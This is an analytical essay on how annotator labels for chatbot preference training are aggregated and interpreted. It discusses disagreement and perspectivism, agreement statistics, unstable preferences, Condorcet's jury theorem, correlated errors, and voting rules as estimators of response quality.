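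Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but the evidence does not support a claim that strong. The annotators had not seen these 21 principles. One who went against them might have made a mistake or noticed something the list leaves out, or GPT-4o might have misapplied a principle. Among AI labelers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the principles in 9.3 percent of the pairs from Anthropic's data and GPT-4o in fewer than 1 percent, but GPT-4o had also decided which responses the principles favored, so its low figure largely reflects consistency with its own judgments.

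More detailed instructions for an AI labeler do not always produce more useful labels. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six prompts for a labeler that scored responses from 0 to 9, then trained a language model on each set of labels. The trained model averaged 43.5 on a set of benchmarks with the simplest prompt, which showed one response at a time and gave no guidelines. It averaged 40.3 with the most elaborate prompt, which showed two responses, gave detailed guidelines and required an explanation. Most of the drop came from showing two responses at once, and the detailed guidelines accounted for about 0.9 points.

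He and colleagues suggest that simple prompts let labelers use their own judgment and so match real preferences better. But they measured how well the trained models performed on tests of chat, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and did not compare the labels with anyone's preferences. Language models also wrote the detailed guidelines in this experiment. Guidelines from people who had worked out what they wanted, like those that led Röttger's annotators to agree, might have worked better.

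## Is disagreement among annotators error or information?

Annotators who follow the same instructions still disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Suppose three of five annotators choose the short response. One developer might record it as the better response and discard the two dissenting labels, or drop the pair as too contested. Another might keep all five labels and record who gave each, a practice known as perspectivism.

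Majority voting makes most sense if the comparison has a correct label that the dissenting annotators missed, while keeping their labels makes sense if their disagreement may be informative. Either practice can be used whether the score is read as measuring quality or preference, even though majority voting seems to fit the quality reading and keeping dissenting labels seems to fit the preference reading.

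### Looking for the correct label

Majority voting and filtering are both common ways to handle disagreement among annotators. According to Zhang and colleagues, the published version of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, leaves out examples on which annotators disagreed strongly. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and criticized the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise, which they called a "consensus trap".

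A more elaborate method estimates how reliable each annotator is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every comparison has a "latent true preference" that nobody observes. They estimate how often each annotator would choose A, choose B or call a tie when A is truly better, when B is, and when the two are equal. Their algorithm uses these estimates to infer the most probable true preference for each pair, then uses the inferred preferences to update the estimates, and repeats.

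The language model then trains on the inferred labels, and pairs on which reliable annotators agree count for more:

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H) / λ))

H measures how divided the vote is, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. Votes from reliable annotators count more. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and rises towards 1, and λ controls how sharply the weight changes. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 pair gets 0.51. The weight never falls below one half, so even a badly divided pair pushes the model towards the inferred winner.

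Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks, but their method rates annotators' reliability using labels inferred from the same annotators. This can work well when mistakes are scattered. But if a fifth of the annotators always preferred short answers and the rest preferred long ones, the method would probably rate that fifth as unreliable, even though they reported their taste accurately. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to impose a single objectively correct answer, but they describe the latent preference as reflecting a "ground-truth quality difference".

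### When low agreement is a bad sign

People who build datasets usually report how much their annotators agree. For two annotators, the standard statistic is Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as Fleiss' kappa but calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label.

Suppose two annotators say whether each of 100 responses is acceptable. The first accepts 70, the second accepts 60, and they give the same verdict on 80. If they had judged independently at those rates, both would have accepted 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent and both would have rejected 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent, so they would have agreed 54 percent of the time by chance. Therefore

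kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

and the annotators got a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The correction can produce odd results when nearly all labels are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5 percent of the time. Kappa was 0, because anyone who accepts everything would agree with the second annotator 99.5 percent of the time.

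Whether a low kappa counts against a dataset depends on what the labels are for. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. If each slide has one right grade, many of those grades must be wrong. The same kappa among people choosing between two poems might show only that readers have different tastes. A kappa of 0.9 would then be more worrying, because it could mean that the developers had recruited one kind of reader or told the annotators what to prefer.

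### The case for keeping every label

Much of the argument for perspectivism comes from tasks that look more factual than choosing between poems. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe experiments in which workers identified the medical relation each sentence expressed. One sentence says that when antibiotics were scarce in World War II, people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus. One reader might infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not matter, while another might object that the sentence never says so. Workers disagreed about this sentence but not about one that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Their disagreement was informative because it showed which sentence was vague.

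A developer who saw only the majority label could not tell the two sentences apart. More detailed guidelines would not necessarily help. Aroyo and Welty mention guidelines that treat geographic relations as fixed, so that a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving Washington counts as placing her there. They call forcing agreement in this way "perfuming the agreement scores".

Aroyo and Welty also make a much stronger claim, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Their examples don't support this. Workers can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence says that antibiotics treat typhus, but whether antibiotics do treat typhus doesn't depend on the workers' judgments. Their own procedure also accounts for bad labels. After setting aside the least clear sentences, they classify workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd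 and don't generally agree with anyone else.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. Questions such as whether a picture contains a bird usually have a single answer, but people giving their best judgment on whether a comment is toxic may still differ because the comment is ambiguous or because several answers are plausible. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors, such as slips of attention.

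A careful annotator with a false belief is hard to place in this scheme. The annotators who chose $96 in the shirt example may have been attentive and used their best judgment. Plank lists separating errors from useful variation as an unsolved problem and urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, which would at least let others work on it.

Basile and colleagues distinguish two versions of perspectivism. In the *weak* version, developers collect many labels for each item but combine them into one, for example by a vote weighted toward reliable annotators. In the *strong* version, they keep all the labels for training and testing. Basile and colleagues admit that this costs more, because each item needs several annotators, and that it makes models harder to evaluate, because there is no single correct answer to compare them with.

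### What annotators of chatbot responses disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagree about chatbot responses, using two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 about 12,000, including those omitted from its published version. Annotators favored opposite responses in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

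Three of the researchers then read 50 contested examples from each dataset and noted what might have caused the disagreement. They could note more than one cause per example.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
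| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

One of the unclear requests told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who chose different responses may have understood the request differently.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. This is plausible because length and formatting are prominent among the causes they identify, but they inferred those causes by reading the responses. One response may be much longer than the other even if no annotator chose it for its length. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Some annotators may also have missed mistakes in the responses, in which case their labels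 would reflect an oversight and not just a difference in taste.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to decide how much a task depends on personal beliefs before choosing how to treat disagreement. That advice is hard to apply to a whole dataset of chatbot responses, since the same two responses can differ in both length and accuracy. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, traces disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators. It separates systematic from random variation because models can learn only the systematic kind. But systematic variation may still be error, as when some annotators share a misconception.

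Knowing who gave a label may also explain little of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the researchers also considered combinations of traits. Li and colleagues argue that the small effect is still systematic, and that it could not have been large because most of the variation is between prompts. But on these figures, a person's age and politics are a poor guide to how they will rate a prompt.

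Training on every annotator's label doesn't guarantee that a Bradley–Terry score will reflect disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority labels from MultiPref and another on all the individual labels. On pairs where annotators agreed, the majority-label model gave its favored response a probability of 79 percent on average, and the individual-label model gave 67 percent. Both models were about as decisive on contested pairs. The individual-label model had learned to be less confident in general, but not which pairs divide people. A reward model that learned a range of scores for each response was better at telling contested pairs from the rest.

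### Labels without a settled preference

Whether developers outvote a label or keep it, they assume that it expresses some view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that this assumption is often false, drawing on about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions.

Some labels may express no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same policy question months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion on the issue, and such answers are called *non-attitudes*. A majority of non-attitudes isn't evidence that a label is correct, and a perspectivist who preserves them is recording views that nobody holds.

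Other labels reflect *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A treatment sounds better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. An annotator might similarly choose the more detailed of two answers on one day and the shorter one on another.

Annotators may also understand a criterion differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, so they may choose different responses even if they have the same values. Asking them again won't reveal this, because each can apply their own sense of the word consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

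They looked for unstable labels in PRISM, the dataset that contained the question about the South African president. They found 683 pairs of near-duplicates that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (20 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 44 of the 136 had exactly the same prompt and response from the same model. In one of these cases, a participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello".

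Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or carelessness, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. They classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the exchange, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages ended up in that category. They acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected only cases where the scores differed.

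Some of the differences could come from how PRISM collected ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to move a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without showing them a number. The researchers accept that this adds noise to each person's ratings. The same words can also deserve different scores in different conversations. "You're welcome" is a fine reply, but a participant may rate it lower if the advice before it was poor.

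Some non-attitudes matter differently depending on whether the score measures preference or quality. One participant scored the same accurate answer, about whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find), 89 and 15 on two occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues may be right that this person had no real preference about the answer, in which case there was no preference for the score to measure. But the answer was accurate both times, so if the score measures quality, there was still something to measure, and the participant was just an unreliable judge of it.

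A retest better shows how often annotators' choices are unstable. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest, annotators made the same choice 68 percent of the time. Annotators in that study could also say that two responses were about the same, and they did so in 148 of 821 judgments (18 percent). If the researchers had required a choice, those judgments would have become ordinary preference labels.

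Ghafouri and colleagues also used the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* to test whether wording affects ratings. For three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions on running a nuclear reactor dangerously and 0 to a similar request in different words. For four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 7.9 percent of cases, annotators rated the prompt judged less harmful more than 15 points higher.

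These results depend on a single researcher's view of which prompts were equivalent or worse. Annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average than the second, so they may have seen a real difference between them. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output. Even so, a difference of opinion about the wording hardly explains a change from 100 to 0.

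### What happened when the inconsistent annotators were removed

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts when they filtered out inconsistent annotators. It's easy to read this as the share of harm labels that depend on people who contradict themselves, but their measure of inconsistency was different. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

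inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to suggest weak or absent preferences. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to very harmful. Someone who rates five privacy prompts at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 because they differ in seriousness could have a ratio near 1. Someone who gives all five a 90, but whose ratings vary more on other topics, would look very consistent. The measure may therefore penalize annotators for noticing differences.

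To see how filtering would affect a typical project, the researchers split the annotators at the median of this measure. They repeatedly drew panels of five and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. The majority vote changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when panels came from only the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they came from only the less consistent half. Seventeen prompts are 11.3 percent of the total, but the published figure is 18.6 percent. That figure seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent.

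The verdicts on many of these prompts could also change easily, because Li and colleagues had deliberately included many borderline cases. They aimed to take 64 percent of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would have changed if they had removed half the annotators at random. Verdicts would probably change far less often on ordinary chatbot prompts, most of which are plainly harmless.

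The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can shift a small panel's ratings in a particular direction. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the other half's ratings were not just random noise around the same opinions. This makes it harder to justify removing the less consistent annotators. If they tend to be more permissive, filtering them out may remove a point of view along with some careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

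Their practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed measure. They suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 percent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers could then see which annotators contradict themselves without assuming that the majority is right.

### Different perspectives on one standard

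Developers can keep every annotator's label and still treat the score as a measure of quality. Suppose a user asks how much medicine to give a sick child. Four annotators find the response clear and reassuring, but a fifth, a nurse, rejects it because the dose is too high. A majority vote would discard the nurse's label, which is the most important of the five. A developer who kept all the labels and knew who gave them could trust the nurse about the dose and the other four about whether the instructions are easy to follow. All five labels would then be partial evidence about the same standard, whether this is a good response to a worried parent.

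Basile and colleagues have this use in mind as well as representing minority views. They recommend perspectivism for medical diagnosis, where most annotators can get a hard case wrong and the real experts may be a minority. They also suggest using the separate labels to learn which mistakes people typically make. This suggestion would make no sense if every label were correct from the annotator's own point of view.

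Correcting labels also doesn't commit a developer to the quality reading. One PRISM participant gave a score of 91 to a response that just repeated the user's message word for word, and gave the same response 50 another time. A developer who only wanted to know what people like could reasonably discard the 91, because the participant probably hadn't read the response.

Only the quality reading allows a label from a careful, consistent and sincere annotator to be wrong. In the shirt example, a developer who has kept every label can check whether the 31 annotators who chose $100 did better than the majority on other arithmetic questions. If they did, the developer can trust them over the majority.

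## When is a majority of annotators evidence of quality?

When most annotators choose the same response, developers often take this as evidence that the response is better. A theorem from 1785 shows that a majority can be very strong evidence, but only if there is a correct answer, annotators tend to find it, and they don't all make the same mistakes. The 69 annotators who chose $96 in the shirt example were a clear majority, but they were wrong, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

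### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each judge is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

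If three judges err independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
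| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2% |

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the first part by adding two judges at a time. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the existing judges split by a single vote. Three judges favor the wrong answer 2–1 with probability 0.189, and two newcomers who are both right (probability 0.49) then correct the verdict. The three favor the right answer 2–1 with probability 0.441, and two newcomers who are both wrong (probability 0.09) then spoil it. The net gain is 0.189 × 0.49 − 0.441 × 0.09, or about 0.053, which raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4 to 83.7 percent. For any odd number of judges n = 2m + 1,

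gain = C(n, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m judges out of n. Only the last factor can be negative, so two more judges help if p is above one half and hurt if it is below. The second part of the theorem follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large group, the share of judges who are right will be close to p, and if p is 0.7, that share is a majority.

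The percentages in the table are averages over all possible vote counts, and the majority in a close vote can be much less likely to be right. For 14 judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the majority a 93.8 percent chance of being right before anyone votes, but only 84.5 percent after an 8–6 vote.

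### Is there a correct answer?

Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. The shirt question clearly meets this assumption, but it is much less clear that one of three wedding toasts is the correct one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even a moral standard that a society has constructed for itself satisfies the assumption, provided the standard existed before the vote. By the same reasoning, a company's style guide would satisfy it, and a majority of annotators could be good evidence of what the guide requires. But if "better" just means "chosen by most annotators", the majority can't be wrong, and its vote isn't evidence of anything further.

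The trouble is often that the question is ambiguous. The encyclopedia gives the example of a presidential election, where voters could be choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. An annotator asked which response is "better" faces a similar ambiguity, and the theorem can't be applied until someone resolves it.

A variant of the theorem is closer to the preference reading. People vote for whatever they believe serves their own interests, and the correct outcome is the one that serves most of them. But voters can be mistaken about what serves them. If 100 people want to know what a shirt originally cost, "$100" serves all of them, even though 69 would choose the other response. A developer who cares only about what serves users therefore has a reason to distrust the vote. The variant also ignores how much each person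 gains or loses, which was the problem for the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant.

### Do annotators beat chance?

In the shirt example, only 31 percent of annotators were right. If a developer drew panels of five from a large pool with the same proportion, the majority would be right about 18 percent of the time. With panels of 101, the majority would almost never be right.

Annotators don't all need to be equally good. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) cites a proof that a very large group will still find the right answer if its members' average accuracy is above one half. It also shows that this guarantee can still hold if judges learn how reliable they are and abstain when they lack confidence. But Karge's judges find out after every practice task whether they were right. Annotators who have never discovered that they get discounts wrong have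 no reason to abstain.

Good average accuracy across all prompts isn't enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people can be right more often than not overall but wrong more often than not on a particular kind of question, such as a trial where honest-looking witnesses are lying. For annotators, that kind might be questions where the wrong answer looks more thorough.

### A shared liking for length

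Annotators who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, habits or a misconception. These common causes violate the theorem's assumption of independence. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

Suppose the longer response is the better one in five pairs out of six, and annotators choose the longer response 80 percent of the time whether or not it is better. Each annotator is then right 70 percent of the time overall, like the judges in Condorcet's theorem, but adding annotators does not improve the majority's accuracy in the same way.

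| Number of annotators | Majority right when the longer response is better | Majority right when it is worse | Majority right over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 79% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 83% |

If annotators share a preference for longer responses, the majority vote of a very large panel is exactly as accurate as a program that counts words and picks the longer response. When the longer response is worse, each added annotator makes the wrong verdict more likely, yet the larger panel makes the vote look more convincing. A shared preference for confident answers would have the same effect.

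The example also shows why it is hard to meet both of the theorem's conditions on judges at once. Annotators beat chance across all pairs, but their errors are correlated. Among only the pairs where the longer response is worse, their errors are independent, but they do worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It describes a more realistic theorem in which larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases where the evidence isn't misleading. In the example, that share is five in six.

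Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent votes a correlated group is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors. In the example it is about 0.24, so 100 annotators are worth about 4 independent ones, and no number of annotators could be worth more than 4.2. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate a majority's accuracy:

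P(majority right) ≈ Φ( (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / effective votes) )

Φ is again the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. For the 100 annotators, the corrected formula gives about 81 percent, close to the true figure of 83 percent. Without the correction, it would give more than 99.99 percent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in nine language models from seven model families, all released in 2024 or 2025. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Kohli also tested the models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses with fixed correct labels. The majority was right on 92.7 percent of these pairs, fewer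 than the 95.5 percent that the best single model got right.

Human annotators seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. However, the "correct" answer on those tasks was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. The estimate may therefore overstate annotators' independence.

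Developers should not necessarily keep annotators apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, discussion makes people's judgments more alike but usually also better informed. If one annotator explained the discount calculation to the other 99, their labels would be much less independent and much more often right.

### Finding reliable annotators without an answer key

If a developer knows how accurate each annotator is, weighting their votes by accuracy is better than taking a simple majority. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, imagines a central bank where two members have been right 90 percent of the time and three have been right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right. Each of the two better members then counts about 5.4 times as much as each of the other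 three. If the better two disagree, the side with at least two of the other three wins. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other.

Developers seldom know these accuracies. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate them for medical records, where a patient's "true" response may be unavailable. The method usually starts by using the vote on each item as a first guess at the correct label. It then alternates between estimating the annotators' error rates and updating the probable labels (Toloka, *DawidSkene* documentation), much as Huang and colleagues' method does.

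It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without any correct answers, but the rates at which annotators agree contain the information. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla make independent errors that don't favor either response, and each response is equally likely to be the better one. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(Ann and Ben agree) = p_Ann × p_Ben + (1 − p_Ann) × (1 − p_Ben)

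If Ann and Ben agree on 74 percent of pairs, Ann and Carla on 58 percent, and Ben and Carla on 56 percent, solving the three equations gives accuracies of 90 percent for Ann, 80 percent for Ben and 60 percent for Carla.

But the equations have a second solution, in which Ann is right 10 percent of the time, Ben 20 percent and Carla 40 percent, and it fits the agreement rates equally well. To choose between the two, the developer has to assume that annotators are usually right, though the developer may have hoped to learn whether they are.

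The method also treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so shared mistakes can distort its ratings. If the 69 annotators who chose $96 made the same error on many discount questions, they would keep agreeing with one another, and the method would probably rate them as accurate and the other 31 as poor. In Kohli's main test, the method was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy was only slightly better than the simple majority, at 72.2 percent.

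### From two answers to a ranking

With three or more answers, majorities can contradict one another. Young gives an example of Condorcet's in which 33 of 60 voters put a above b, 42 put b above c, and 35 put c above a, so every option loses to one of the others. Young supposes that the options are policies for reducing crime, so there is a correct ranking by how well they work. If each voter orders each pair of policies correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and all these judgments are independent, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons.

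The ranking a, b, c agrees with 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 comparisons. The ranking b, c, a agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, more than any other ranking. With p = 0.6, the observed votes would be about five times as likely if b, c, a were correct as if a, b, c were. A voting rule is a *maximum likelihood estimator* if it picks the answer that would make the observed votes most probable.

The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the answer that is most likely to be best. Condorcet thought that an answer that beats every other by a majority was the likeliest to be best, but Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. Suppose five doctors rank three answers to a medical question. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both of the others 3–2, while B has the highest Borda score. Applying Condorcet's assumptions,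 and treating every ranking as equally likely beforehand, gives these probabilities:

| Each doctor orders a pair correctly | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 70% of the time | 62% | 37% | 1% |

So if the doctors are only slightly better than chance, Borda's choice is more likely to be right, and if they are fairly reliable, the majority's choice is. To decide which rule to use, the developer needs to know how reliable the doctors are as well as how they ranked the options.

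Research in this tradition, which Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) call epistemic social choice in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, treats votes as noisy reports of a hidden truth. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, reverse the usual question by asking what kind of errors would make a familiar voting rule the maximum likelihood estimator of that truth. For Borda's rule with three answers, one possibility is that each voter independently ranks the best answer first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. For some other common rules, no pattern of independent errors with the same probabilities for every voter works. If errors don't have to be independent, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, because one can assume that the votes on which it gives a wrong result never occur.

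Bradley–Terry training fits a reward model by maximum likelihood. If annotators' errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores estimate true quality. But many voting rules, including some designed only to find a compromise, can also be interpreted as estimating quality under some assumption about voters' errors. So the possibility of interpreting Bradley–Terry scores this way is not evidence that they estimate quality.

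### The wisdom of which crowd?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, base a training method on what they call the "wisdom of the crowd". Their annotators can say that a response is "slightly better" as well as "better", and the method turns these labels into numbers, such as 0.75 and 1. The central assumption is

average label for a pair = P(A preferred to B)

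where the probability on the right is the share of the whole population that considers A better. Different annotators may give different labels, but their average must equal this share.

Liu and colleagues explain the assumption with a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The comparison is misleading because the ox's weight didn't depend on what the crowd guessed, whereas the share of people who prefer a response is a fact about the crowd. As in polling, if annotators are a random sample of the population and each reports a simple choice, the share of annotators who prefer a response will on average match the share in the population, even if everyone has poor judgment.

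If the 100 annotators in the shirt example represented the population, the target for the $96 response would be 0.69, which is the right number to learn on the preference reading. A method designed to learn which answer is correct would have a target of 0, since $96 is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would think the response better. Annotators would then be forecasting public opinion, and their forecasts could be wrong. An annotator who knew that the shirt cost $100, but also knew how many people make the discount mistake, should label the $96 response "slightly better". Liu and colleagues' experiments found that finer-grained labels produced more accurate reward models than simple choices, so the method may well be useful as a more efficient way to learn what a population thinks.

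Anthropic's researchers used the same phrase about their early chatbot data, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. For factual labels, that hope depends on Condorcet's conditions. Merging factual labels into a single verdict depends on them too, and Coyne thinks reasoning like Condorcet's may justify the practice.

### Majority rule as a fair procedure

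People also defend majority rule without claiming that majorities tend to be right. Young distinguishes a "rationalist" tradition, in which voters disagree because some have misjudged which option is best, from a "relativist" one, in which they disagree because they have different preferences or values. For a relativist, voting is meant to find a fair compromise, so no correct answer has to exist. The two traditions can lead to the same voting rule, and developers who use majority labels may not have decided which they believe.

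Coyne describes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements and notes that many people think it gives even the losers a reason to accept the result. That reason is stronger when there are many votes on different issues, because people who lose one may win another. It plausibly justifies using majority labels for the tone of a chatbot's replies, if the annotators represent its users. It is weaker for users who are always in the minority, such as those who want short answers when most people want long ones, because they would lose on nearly every prompt. The 40 or so contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT were not a representative group.

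When some annotators are known to be better judges, accuracy requires giving them more votes, as Young's formula does, but fairness would normally require giving everyone one vote. If a nurse and four other people disagree about a child's dose of medicine, a developer should listen to the nurse. Equal votes are much easier to defend when the five disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

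The philosopher David Estlund tries to combine the two justifications. Coyne's comparison with jurors comes from Estlund, who applies it to political representatives. A jury's verdict counts both because it is likely to be accurate and because of how the court selected the jurors. Neither justification can replace the other. A coin toss would also be fair, but nobody would want to settle a murder trial that way. A panel of hand-picked experts might be more accurate without having any right to decide for everyone else.

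Estlund doesn't rely on Condorcet's theorem, which he considers "too shaky a basis" because he doubts that voters are competent in the way it requires. He accepts that some people may be better judges than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by those chosen. This is a strong objection to giving self-declared moral experts extra votes on how a chatbot should answer political questions. It has little force for the shirt question, because anyone can check who calculates discounts correctly by taking 20 percent off $100.

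## How often do people prefer the worse answer?

How often people prefer the worse answer depends mostly on how hard its errors are to spot. In studies where researchers could check the facts, people tended to choose a correct answer over a wrong one, but less reliably on harder questions. In one experiment, evaluators accepted about 70 percent of a model's wrong answers as correct.

### Confident answers hide errors

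Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

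Raters may have noticed the factual errors and forgiven them, or they may have missed them. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, and checking a fact takes more work than noticing a refusal. The difference matters even if the score measures preference rather than quality, because a rater who missed an error might have changed the rating after learning of it.

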